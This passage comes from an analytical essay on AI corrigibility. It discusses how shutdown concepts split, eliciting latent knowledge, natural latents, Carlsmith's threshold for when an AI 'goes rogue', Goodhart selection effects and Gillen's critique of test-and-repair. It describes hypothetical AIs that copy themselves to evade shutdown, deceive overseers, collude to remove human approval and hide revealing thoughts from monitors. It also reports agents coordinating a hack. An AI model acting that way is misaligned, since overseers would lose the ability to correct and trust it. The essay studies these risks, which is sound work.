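| Running | None | No | No |
| Stopped | None | Yes | Yes |
| Running | Running | No | No |
| Stopped | Running | Yes | No |

Both readings give the same answer in the first two rows and differ only in the last. Training covered only the first two rows, so more training of the same kind would not favour either reading, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun.

Suppose the overseer tells the agent to stop halfway through a long job. An agent with the first reading could hand the job to a copy on another server and then stop, believing that it had obeyed. It would not have to resent correction or hide anything. An agent with the second reading could make the opposite mistake, shutting down copies that a hospital relied on when the overseer only wanted to free up one machine. The right reading depends on why the overseer pressed the button, so this is a question about what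 people want, as it was with carbon-14. (An agent that can start copies has also gained a new option, which raises problems of its own.)

De Blanc's method would not settle how to translate "off", because the result depends on what the agent's sensor detects. If the sensor shows only whether this process is running, the last row gives the same reading as the old "off", so matching the sensor readings favours translating it as "off". If the sensor shows whether any copy answers messages, matching the readings favours the opposite translation.

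A real system would have more than four states. Suppose the agent also learns that a scheduled task might restart it, and that a successor it helped to train might be running. There are now four yes-or-no facts, which give 16 states. Training covered two of these states. Each of the other 14 could count as "off" or not, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to extend the concept. Most are so absurd that people would never consider them. An AI might ignore them too, but only if it finds the same few readings natural as people do.

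### Reporting in someone else's concepts

Repair in Christiano's basin starts when the AI tells people about a flaw. After an ontological shift, the AI may understand the flaw in terms people don't have. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how developers could train an AI to report what it knows in such cases. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty is learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

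In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show if it follows a given plan, and people judge the predicted video. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. The AI must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the video. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal model and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

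Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The humans' network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The AI's might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The reporter they want, the direct translator, answers by checking the points inside the vault. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If the developers train only on cases that people judge correctly, the two reporters give identical answers. They differ once the AI finds a plan that fools people, which is when an honest report matters most.

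Developers may not be able to rely on simplicity to make training favour the translator as AIs become more capable. The translator may be simpler at first, because it only has to look something up, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the simulator's size depends only on the humans, while the translator can grow as the AI's model becomes larger and less like theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes 1,000 lines of code, and that the translator takes 50 lines for the first AI and 50% more for each successor than for the one before. The translator is shorter for the first eight AIs, but for the ninth it needs about 1,280 lines. The same training method could then produce honest reports at one level of capability and dishonest ones at the next.

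Christiano and colleagues also considered using AI assistants to improve the humans' understanding. This helps, but in the worst case the model that best predicts what the camera shows contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. They thought a clean mismatch, such as atoms in place of solid objects, was fairly unlikely. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which a person wouldn't recognize the AI's internal categories as concepts. They were more hopeful about penalizing computing time, since the translator can reuse work the AI has already done, but they didn't show that this would be enough.

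Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that training methods cannot guarantee honesty if they give feedback only on the agent's behaviour and do not favour any one of several equally capable agents over the others. If the evaluator gives perfect feedback in training but makes mistakes elsewhere, these methods may produce a simulator, an agent that reports what its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent they produce will be a simulator.

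The proof assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty exists even without an ontological shift. A shift adds another difficulty, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question refers to nothing in the AI's model. Their theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce a simulator in practice, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internals rather than only its behavior.

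### Concepts that any good model would contain

The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more hopeful about translation. He argues that the world contains natural abstractions, high-level concepts that many different minds will learn because they summarize the world efficiently. If "tree" is one of them, an AI with very different internals will still have an equivalent concept.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be certain that another has an equivalent concept. (A latent is something an agent infers and does not observe directly.) They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same two parts of the world with latents of their own. The conditions are:

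- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in the two parts.
- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other. Alice's latent and Bob's must both meet this condition.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough on its own to work out Alice's latent.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Given the first two conditions, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent has to account for everything that connects the two parts. If Alice can read her latent off either part alone, it is part of what connects them, so Bob's must contain it. The converse holds because Bob could use either whole part as his latent, and that part determines Alice's latent only if she can read hers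 off it alone.

Temperature is a good example. You can estimate the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any moderately large region of it, and once you know the temperature, the details of distant regions are independent of each other. Any model that predicts the gas equally well and accounts for how its regions are connected must contain something that determines the temperature.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails, so knowing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. (A fair coin toss has one bit.) The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

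In the shutdown example, suppose that a console and a power meter both show whether the process is running. Either one is enough to tell, so "off" is a natural latent over the two. It will survive in any later model that makes the same predictions about the console and the meter and explains how they are connected. But the concept that survives is "this process has stopped", and an overseer who wanted to halt a dangerous model needed "off" to mean that the model had stopped running everywhere.

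The concept "nothing is running" does much worse. Suppose the process and its copy run on separate machines, each half the time and independently. Before anyone looks, there are about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether anything is running. Checking one machine still leaves 0.5 bits on average, because if that machine is idle, the other might still be running. The redundancy condition therefore fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee that another agent has this concept. If one switch controlled both machines, a single check would be enough, but then the two readings would never disagree.

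Several concepts that corrigibility needs seem more like "nothing is running" than like temperature. Whether someone is in charge, for example, can depend on contracts, permissions and recent decisions that no single observation reveals. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist. Even where they do, and translation is guaranteed to be possible, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

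### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers can also compare the representations that trained networks learn. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. This would support Wentworth's view. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence came from how researchers measured similarity. Larger networks score as more similar even when they have nothing in common, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare.

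To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between images and texts to measure how similar two models looked by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 image-text pairs. On one standard measure of overall geometry, the correction lowered the correlation between a pair's similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they instead measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models shared, where the overlap expected by chance is about 1%. More capable models increasingly match in which items are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

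Researchers still dispute how to interpret this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the measures are stricter and looser criteria within one mathematical ordering, so they can disagree without any being wrong. In their experiments, the criteria that independently trained models reliably met depended on the training method and objective. Changing the training method could therefore change how much the models have in common.

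Agreement about neighbours rises with capability, which is encouraging, but two models could both place "stopped", "paused" and "shut down" close together and still disagree about whether a program with a running copy is off. Gröger and colleagues tested language models from older families such as BLOOM and LLaMA. These models learned from human-written text, which is an obvious reason for them to share human categories, so the results are weak evidence about concepts that an AI develops for itself.

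### Asking the overseer

A corrigible agent can ask its overseer for help when one of its concepts splits. For example, an agent that discovered copies could explain them to its overseer and ask which type of "off" the overseer wants.

Asking the overseer gives the agent information it doesn't have. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant wondered where an automatic method of translating concepts would get its knowledge of our values if its training data contained only answers to objective questions. The overseer's answer gives the shutdown agent information about the last row of the table that its training didn't provide.

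The agent needs to ask only about ambiguities where it would act differently depending on the reading. In the shutdown example, this happens only when a copy is running or the agent might start one. While it waits for an answer, it could stop its own process, start no copies, and leave a list of any that exist.

Whether the agent asks depends on how uncertain it is. If acting on the wrong reading is 100 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that its reading is wrong. It will ask if it considers both readings equally likely, but not if "this process has stopped" seems so natural that it is 99.5% confident in that reading, even though nothing in its training justified that confidence. Asking helps when the agent has more than one reading in mind and is still unsure which one people meant.

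It fails when the agent doesn't notice the split. A model trained from scratch may know about copies from the start and learn "this process has stopped" as the only meaning of "off", so it would notice no change. A concept might also shift a little with each update, so that the agent never has both the old and new meanings to compare. Developers could detect both problems by comparing old and new models, but only on cases they think to test.

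The overseer also has to understand the question. An agent can easily ask about copies because people already know what copies are. If it had to ask about a split between two concepts that people lack, the translation problem would return. An agent that had learned to simulate its overseer might never raise the question if the overseer would not have thought of it.

The concept of an overseer can split too. In *ontology identification*, the AI becomes unsure where to find its programmers, because it believes that programmers consist of carbon atoms and can now find only quantum fields. A more ordinary case would be a merger between two companies where AI assistants answer much of the staff's mail. The agent could ask everyone who might be its overseer, and if they all agreed, it would not need to know which of them was in charge. If they disagreed, it would still have to decide whose answer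 counts.

### A character with no examples to follow

A more capable AI may also develop concepts that have no counterpart in its training. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that this will make attempts to align a superintelligence by giving it a good character fail. Those attempts rest on the theory that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and later training selects one character, or persona, such as Anthropic's Claude. In this theory, developers need relatively few examples to select a helpful character because the model has already learned what helpful people are like. Bostock thinks this works fairly well at present.

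But the model has never seen text by a superintelligence. (Human authors wrote the words of the kind superintelligences in novels.) To produce a superintelligence, developers would probably have to reward the model for solving huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems, and its character would have to extend to matters that no person has thought about. Bostock illustrates this with invented words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". People's values would also develop if people became much wiser, but by a different process, so Bostock expects the model's values to end up different from theirs.

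Bostock adds that natural latents don't help, because a superintelligence would predict the world better than people do. This is too strong, because Wentworth and Lorell require agreement about only two parts of the world. A superintelligence could agree with people about a console and a power meter while knowing far more about everything else. But their guarantee doesn't hold wherever the superintelligence's predictions differ from ours, and it doesn't establish what a good character would do about something we have no concept of.

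The argument is strongest against an AI that has to decide for itself what humanity would want on reflection. An AI with a corrigible character has the simpler option of explaining the new thing to its overseer as well as it can and asking. It can do this without a view on greenge, as long as its concepts of "overseer" and "ask" remain intact through the same training.

One reader objected that people enhancing human intelligence would also have no examples of kind, superintelligent humans to follow. Some enhancement methods might be as risky as training an AI. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't make the AI any safer.

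Another reader expected the model's motivations to persist, because developers reinforce them throughout training. In this reader's view, the model would never notice that it was superintelligent and start guessing how a superintelligence behaves. If it turned against people once it had power, it would have been misaligned all along, like Byrnes's system with the frogs.

A third suggested that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model would already have done. A superintelligent version might then be the familiar character, except that it always takes the right step on the first try, and the amount of selection would limit how far the character could change. That limit may be loose. If the ordinary model takes the best step one time in eight, it will take ten best steps in a row about once in a billion attempts. Selection that strong could change the character a great deal,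 though it might leave the character's kindness alone if kindness didn't affect which attempts succeeded.

Bostock's own forecast partly supports the second reader. In the comments, Bostock expects future Claude models to have conflicting drives but to keep one of them, the drive to write code for Anthropic, to the end, because training will keep reinforcing it. If so, a trait can survive to superintelligence as long as training keeps rewarding it. Deference to an overseer might survive in the same way, but developers would have to keep training it in situations that the new concepts make possible. Rewarding the model for accepting the shutdown of a single process would not be enough once it had the concept of copies of itself.

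Another reader proposed first aligning AIs that do safety research at roughly human ability, since the training data contains plenty of people like them. Those AIs could then solve the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. The first character would not have to go far beyond its examples, but the AI researchers would still have to find out whether a much more capable successor means the same thing by "off".

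## New options: when the agent can do what it could not do before

An AI can start to behave differently without any change in its goals or concepts, because it has become able to do something new. People liked sugar just as much before they invented ice cream, but they could only start eating ice cream once they knew how to make it. An agent's new option might come from a discovery, a new tool, wider permissions, or enough added skill to carry out a plan that used to be hopeless.

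### When compliance stops paying

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, analyses when an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. He simplifies the AI's decision to a comparison between its best rogue option and its best alternative. One of his examples is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and thinks she has about an even chance of getting away with it. She would gain about $10 million but have to live on the run under another name, and if she failed, the police might come after her. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid getting caught, and how happy she is in her job.

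An agent that compares outcomes in this way departs from its instructions when

p·A + (1 − p)·F > C

Here p is the agent's chance of success, A and F are the values it places on success and failure, and C is the value it places on complying. A includes anything the agent dislikes about the means. If A is 1, F is 0 and C is 0.9, the agent complies until p passes 0.9. It looks equally obedient at p = 0.2 and p = 0.89, but at p = 0.91 it stops complying. Greater capability has only raised p, and the agent's values have not changed.

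Before that point, the agent may report its flaws and accept retraining, since both are part of complying. At that point, the restoring pull disappears all at once. Christiano would say that this agent was corrigible only as a means to its own ends.

The threshold for p is (C − F)/(A − F). If failure is as bad for the agent as success is good, so that F is −1, the threshold rises to 0.95. If the agent dislikes deceiving people enough to take 0.15 off the value of success, A falls to 0.85. That is less than C, so the agent complies even when it is certain to succeed. But a capability gain can undo this protection too. The agent may find a route that involves no deception, which returns A to 1. Or it may be able to do more with what it gains. If success is worth 1.2 before the agent subtracts the same 0.15, it will depart once p passes about 0.86.

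Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. His earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that such an AI hardly needs to worry about failure and can probably find a route it has no objection to. Suppose its scruples have a 90% chance of ruling out any given route, independently of the others. A single route then has a 10% chance of being acceptable, but with fifty routes, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 99.5%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a single scruple, such as not wanting power over people, might rule out all fifty.

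*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) assumes the extreme case, in which an AI that confronts its overseers always succeeds (p = 1) but gives up some reward to do so. Whether it confronts them then depends heavily on its patience. Suppose the agent earns one unit of reward per step, and people will shut it down after ten steps. If it values each step 10% less than the one before, it will sacrifice at most about 3.5 units to stay in control forever. If it values each step only 1% less, it will sacrifice up to about 90.

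*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that it would be more interesting to know how often agents would seek power when they might well fail and failure is costly. The difficulty is deciding which agents to average over. If A, F and C are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, exactly half of all agents depart, whatever the chance of success p. If success is always the best of the three outcomes and failure always the worst, the agents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the share that departs equals the chance of success, so 90% depart when p is 90%. Because the effect of capability depends so much on the population chosen, such averages reveal little about any particular AI.

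### Paying an AI to comply

Developers could try to make compliance more attractive. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to be misaligned, people could pay it a modest amount not to rebel, and it would prefer that likely payment to a smaller chance of gaining much more by rebelling.

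Risk aversion could lead an agent to turn down a gamble it would very probably win. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the utility function −e^(−0.01x), where x is an amount in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 at about $38. Offered either $300 for certain or a gamble that pays $1 million or nothing, it will gamble only if its chance of winning is above about 95%. An agent that cared only about the average payout would gamble at anything above 0.03%. If the chance of losing were ten times smaller, the certain payment would have to be only about $230 larger for the risk-averse agent to still prefer it.

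Forethought accepts that risk aversion fails for AIs that could rebel with near-certain success. If success is completely certain, even a very cautious agent takes the larger amount. One reader worried that risk aversion would also remove warning shots, because an AI that waits until it is almost sure to win never makes a failed attempt that alerts people. The reply was that an AI could be paid to reveal its misalignment, which would warn people without the damage of a failed attempt.

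The preference also has to hold in unfamiliar kinds of decisions. Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to behave as though a written description of a cautious character were always in their instructions. They compared these with models trained directly on menus of gambles using earlier methods, and then changed how the decisions were presented. On two of the four models, the best version of character training led to the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for the direct methods. On the other two, direct training did as well or better. When the researchers removed the menu and let the models divide a budget freely, the directly trained models often staked all of it on the gamble. The caution they had learned about listed options did not carry over to choosing an amount themselves.

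### Choosing from more options

Having more options can also magnify an error in an AI's goals, even if none of the options involves rebellion. Suppose an agent scores each option at its true value plus an independent error. The option with the highest score will tend to have a high true value, but the agent will also tend to overrate it.

If the true value and the error both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the winning score is on average half true value and half error. The best-scoring of 10 options has an expected true value of about 1.09 and an expected error of the same size. For the best-scoring of a million options, both are about 3.44. With more options, the agent overestimates its choice by more, but the choice is still better on average.

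This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The table compares normally distributed error with error that follows a Cauchy distribution, a standard example with very heavy tails. The true values are normally distributed in both cases.

| Number of options | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Cauchy error |
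|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.000006 |

With a million options and Cauchy error, the winner almost certainly has an enormous error, and its true value is no better than that of an option picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for options that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of these options falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, their average true value rises without limit instead.

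Kwa and colleagues also studied training from human feedback, where developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This penalty may not help if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time and very rarely produce an output that the reward model greatly overrates. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, with almost no penalty, even though the model was no more useful than before.

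It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two small open-source reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with very high scores found only small improvements. But many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, so errors in future rewards could be too. The reassuring result for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this assumption probably fails. For example, if an agent can raise its score by diverting resources from something people want, having more options can lead it to an outcome worse than the average option.

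### Agents that do not look for the best

An agent that doesn't look for the highest score is less exposed to these errors. If it picks at random from all the options that score above 1, the expected true value of its choice is about 0.92 with normal error and about 0.54 with Cauchy error. These figures are the same for ten options as for a million, as long as at least one scores above 1. So with Cauchy error, this agent does better than one that takes the best-scoring of ten options, and much better than one that takes the best-scoring of a million.

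The advantage shrinks if the agent raises its minimum score. With Cauchy error, the expected true value falls to about 0.10 when the minimum rises from 1 to 10, and to about 0.01 when the minimum rises to 100. Selecting harder for a high score causes the damage, and a longer list of options matters only because it lets the agent select harder. An AI that never compares a million options could still have this problem if it was trained by comparing millions of outputs and reinforcing the ones that scored highest.

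An agent with modest standards could also accept something terrible, because a new type of option might easily meet those standards and still be harmful. The figures above are based on the assumption that the new options are more numerous than the old ones but otherwise similar.

### Maxima that nobody foresaw

Long before these calculations, Yudkowsky and others had written about the problem on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who chooses a goal because the best way they can think of to achieve it is also good for people. The AI considers more options and finds one that achieves the goal even better but is useless or harmful.

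In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing what it senses, by finding ever simpler descriptions of its observations. He expected such an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that it could make larger gains by building devices that encrypt long strings of repetitive digits and then reveal the key, because each key would suddenly give a very simple description of a string that had looked random. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* tries to explain why people overlook such options. Someone who wants an AI to produce smiles thinks of making people happy, because that is a good thing to do, and doesn't think of covering the galaxy in molecular smiley faces.

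The same problem can arise without any failure of imagination if the bad option doesn't exist yet. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares the options an AI has during development with the larger set it has later. A weak AI whose goal is to produce smiles can get them only by doing its job well, which is good for people. Once it has the larger set, the option it ranks highest is bad for them, even though its way of ranking options hasn't changed. If the AI understands what its programmers would object to, it may also avoid the bad option until they can no longer stop it.

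Developers might respond by forbidding each bad option as it turns up. In the main example in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI that aims to make people happy begins by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As it gets smarter, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on their list. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then pay people to do it, then run an advertising campaign. Each fix seems to work until the AI has more options.

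For example, suppose the AI scores the heroin plan at 1,000, a close substitute at 990 and taking out the garbage at 10. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers that plan to 900, so the AI switches to the substitute. It will return to taking out the garbage only after the programmers have found every plan that scores above 10 and penalized each one enough to bring it below 10, which for some plans takes a penalty of nearly 1,000.

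According to Arbital, this pattern is likely to recur when three conditions hold: the AI is searching for whatever serves its goal, the situation is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar options, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because if you forbid a program to play in the centre square, you can check that no other square counts as the centre. Chess is far too complicated for anyone to list every good move, but it fails the third condition because designers can specify exactly what counts as winning.

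In the comments, Christiano mostly agreed with this reasoning, but he took it as an argument against building AIs that maximize an explicit goal with added exceptions. He thought such a design looked "totally doomed" and expected sensible researchers to avoid it. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was about whether advanced AIs would maximize anything over a large and complicated set of options. He thought they would, and he bet that even Christiano's approval-directed agents would too, once somebody worked out their design in detail.

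### Judging the act itself

An act-based agent avoids the compliance inequality because it chooses actions by what its overseer would think of them rather than by what it could gain. Suppose the agent becomes able to copy itself to an outside server so that nobody can switch it off. If its overseer would object, the agent won't do it, whether the plan has a 10% or a 99% chance of working.

Carlsmith similarly recommends in a later essay that an AI reject any available action that does not follow its instructions. He says it should not try to maximize how often it follows instructions over time, since that would give it a reason to resist shutdown. He compares such an AI to an honest person who refuses to lie today, even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later.

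But people also want AIs to achieve long-term results, such as making a company more profitable over the next ten years. Such an AI has to compare plans by their chances of success. So p affects its reasoning again, and the AI has to rely on its judgement of each act to rule out plans that succeed by unacceptable means.

Removing p does not remove the selection problem either. If an approval-directed agent always takes the action with the highest predicted approval, and its predictions contain errors, then the more actions it can choose from, the more it overrates the one it takes. This is why Yudkowsky's bet matters. Christiano's agent could instead take any action whose predicted approval is high enough, which would weaken the selection but make the agent less useful on hard tasks.

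### Rejecting a limited class of options

Carlsmith's argument is part of a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that the world such an AI would most like to create would be worthless to people. Carlsmith finds the strange drives quite plausible. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI optimizing hard for slightly wrong long-term values would produce a nearly worthless world.

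But Carlsmith denies that safety depends on giving an AI exactly the right long-term values. By the usual reasoning about power, even an AI with perfect values would take over, since that would help it do more good. Carlsmith wants AIs that do not take over at all. He says this requires them to reject a limited class of options, including resisting shutdown and seizing power, in the situations they actually meet, which they can do even if their motives are odd.

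Carlsmith compares recognizing pictures of cats with creating the most catlike image possible. A program with a peculiar concept of a cat may still recognize nearly all ordinary cats, but its most catlike image could be bizarre. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in all of its training and differs only in some unusual cases. That AI may still refuse to lie its way to power, because lying for power may not be one of the cases where the two concepts differ. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that human values are fragile in this way, but no comparable argument that corrigibility is.

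This is a strong reply to anyone who infers disaster from imperfect values alone. Whether it still works when the AI has more options depends on how the AI chooses among those it hasn't rejected as dangerous. Carlsmith describes constraints such as honesty as filters. An honest person checks that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action. Those other grounds can favor actions that the filter should rule out.

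Suppose an agent considers a million plans for a difficult task. One percent of them are dangerous, and its filter catches 99.9% of the dangerous ones, so ten get through. If the agent picks at random from the remaining plans, the chance that it picks a dangerous one is about 1 in 100,000. But if it picks the plan most likely to succeed, and the dangerous plans succeed more often because they exceed limits that the others stay within, it will pick one of the ten. With only a hundred plans, the chance that any dangerous plan gets through would be about 1 in 1,000. So the same filter can be reliable for an agent with few options and fail almost every time for a more capable one.

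Carlsmith recognizes this tension and lists the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem among the main difficulties for his approach. The problem is smaller if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to how well a plan would work, or if a single well-understood reason rules out all the dangerous plans. He hopes developers can identify many of the most important dangerous acts in advance, or instruct the AI to behave corrigibly in general, and then use other AIs to look for gaps.

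Carlsmith also thinks a constraint can be too weak or too strong. An AI that is only somewhat reluctant to lie may decide that taking over the world is worth a lie. But he thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, because an AI too worried about breaking a rule would be of little use. He therefore prefers finite weights, even though a capability gain can make the benefit of breaking a rule large enough to outweigh them.

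### Options that no overseer has considered

Agents sometimes act together in ways that nobody authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which, over several days, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A less dramatic example tests the two replies better. Suppose an AI runs a company's purchasing and finds that it can make agreements with other companies' AIs. They could all agree to stop dealing with suppliers who insist on a person's approval. This would speed up every order, and nobody has permitted or forbidden it. An AI that compares outcomes will probably accept.

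An act-based AI has to predict what its overseer would think of a new option, but the overseer has no opinion yet. If asked in passing, the overseer might say the option sounds efficient, but after a day's thought they might object that no human would be checking the orders any more. The agent gets the right answer only if it predicts the considered opinion, and if it learned from quick ratings, it may have learned to predict the offhand one instead.

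The kind of AI Carlsmith wants would ask whether the agreement takes power away from people in a way they did not intend. It can ask this even when the overseer has no opinion about the agreement, which helps when the option is entirely new. But the AI's concept of power has to cover purchasing agreements, and it may not if training included only obvious cases such as resisting shutdown. The AI's goal of speeding up orders also gives it a reason to look for agreements that fall just outside the concept.

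Either AI could ask the overseer before taking an unfamiliar kind of action. Arbital recommends something close to this, with AIs choosing from a set of approved strategies instead of from everything that nobody has forbidden. The AI could search through a million options first and ask only about the plan it wanted to use. However, that plan would be the one with the highest score out of a million, so the AI probably overrates it. If the overseer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the overseer will overrate it too.

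Developers can also control the AI's options, which lowers p in the inequality without changing the AI's values. Carlsmith suggests making an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, and then testing it extensively before higher-stakes use. By the time the AI got new options, its developers would already have trained and tested it at that level of intelligence. He is most hopeful about this for AIs of intermediate ability, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power. Even with intermediate AIs, developers can withhold only the options they know about, and an agent may find a new use for tools it already has.

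## Whether testing and repair can keep pace with capability

Carlsmith's plan to make an AI more capable only while it has no chance to go rogue depends on tests at one level of capability finding the flaws that will matter at the next. Jeremy Gillen doubts they will. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), he argues that Christiano's basin is mostly another name for ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it fail, work out why and build a better one. A corrigible AI doesn't interfere with this process, but that doesn't make engineers better at finding faults. Gillen expects them to fix everything their tests can reveal and then have nothing left to learn from, while the worst faults remain.

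### A ship tested on a lake

Gillen imagines someone building a completely new type of cargo ship. The builder can test it on a lake as often as they like, but must then promise a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The first versions leak or handle badly when loaded, but these faults are easy to see, and soon the ship passes every test. Most of the work remains, because a storm strains a hull more than any lake can. The builder has to estimate the largest forces ocean waves exert, check that each component can withstand them, and allow for rust, salt, sea life and careless crews. If the builder fixed only the faults that appeared on the lake, the ship would probably not survive the storm.

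The lake stands for the period when an AI has little power, has learned little since training and hasn't thought about how to improve itself. The old ship in the storm stands for an AI that has helped run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself (which engineers approved), and thought hard about why it does what it does.

Gillen thinks AI developers are worse off than shipbuilders because they have no theory comparable to the one shipbuilders use to calculate stresses in advance. Developers' easiest repair is to collect examples of bad behaviour and train against them. The behaviour goes away, but they don't know whether they have removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test.

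Suppose an AI has 40 flaws and the tests reveal 30 of them. Half of the repairs remove the cause, and the other half remove only the visible sign. The AI then passes every test but still has 25 flaws: 10 that the tests missed and 15 that the repairs hid. If nine in ten repairs removed the cause, 13 flaws would remain. If the tests also revealed 38 of the 40 flaws, about 6 would remain. Repeating the same tests wouldn't reduce any of these numbers.

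Gillen accepts that better methods would help, such as interpretability, which examines a network's internal workings, but he objects that the benefit levels off too early. As a made-up example, if each remaining flaw had an independent 5% chance of making the AI uncontrollable later, the overall risk would be 72% with 25 flaws, 49% with 13 and 26% with 6. This example gives both sides some support. Testing and repair that reduced the flaws from 25 to 6 would cut the risk by almost two thirds, but the remaining 26% would still be unacceptable.

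Gillen concludes that the basin approach is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining in detail how an AI's mind might work and which faults could go undetected in every test. He admits that looking for faults can make a person see too many, but he thinks people can also miss faults because they have the intended design in mind.

### Flaws that appear on reflection

Since nobody knows how future AI systems will work inside, Gillen takes his examples from human psychology. A child may form habits of good behaviour that please parents and teachers, then examine those habits as an adult and drop some. An AI might likewise consult its supervisor out of habit. When it later looks for ways to work faster, it might notice that the habit slows it down and decide it has no reason to continue. People also discover some desires only when they become able to fulfil them.

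The most relevant example for Christiano's approval-directed agent is a person who seeks the approval of an imagined overseer. This can fail as the person gets smarter. If the imagined overseer stays simple, the person can win any argument with it. If the person consults it only when it seems to know more than they do, they will eventually stop consulting it. And if they imagine a real mentor in great detail, they will know the mentor's blind spots and can do things the mentor wouldn't notice but would object to on reflection.

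An AI that wanted to help could warn its developers about such flaws, but Gillen thinks that before the change it would be guessing about its future self, much as the developers would. Reading its reasoning might not reveal the flaws either, because an AI has no thoughts about a habit it hasn't noticed. Language models also already do some planning before they write each word, so a future model might avoid writing down a revealing thought.

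In the scenario Gillen considers most likely, developers see a few ambiguous signs in an AI's written reasoning, retrain it until the signs disappear, and then trust it with more freedom. He makes the same criticism of the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which developers try different training environments until an AI's reasoning looks right and then rely on it to oversee its successors. If 5% of training environments produce a corrigible AI and another 20% produce one that only looks corrigible, four out of five AIs that look corrigible are not.

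### A middle stage

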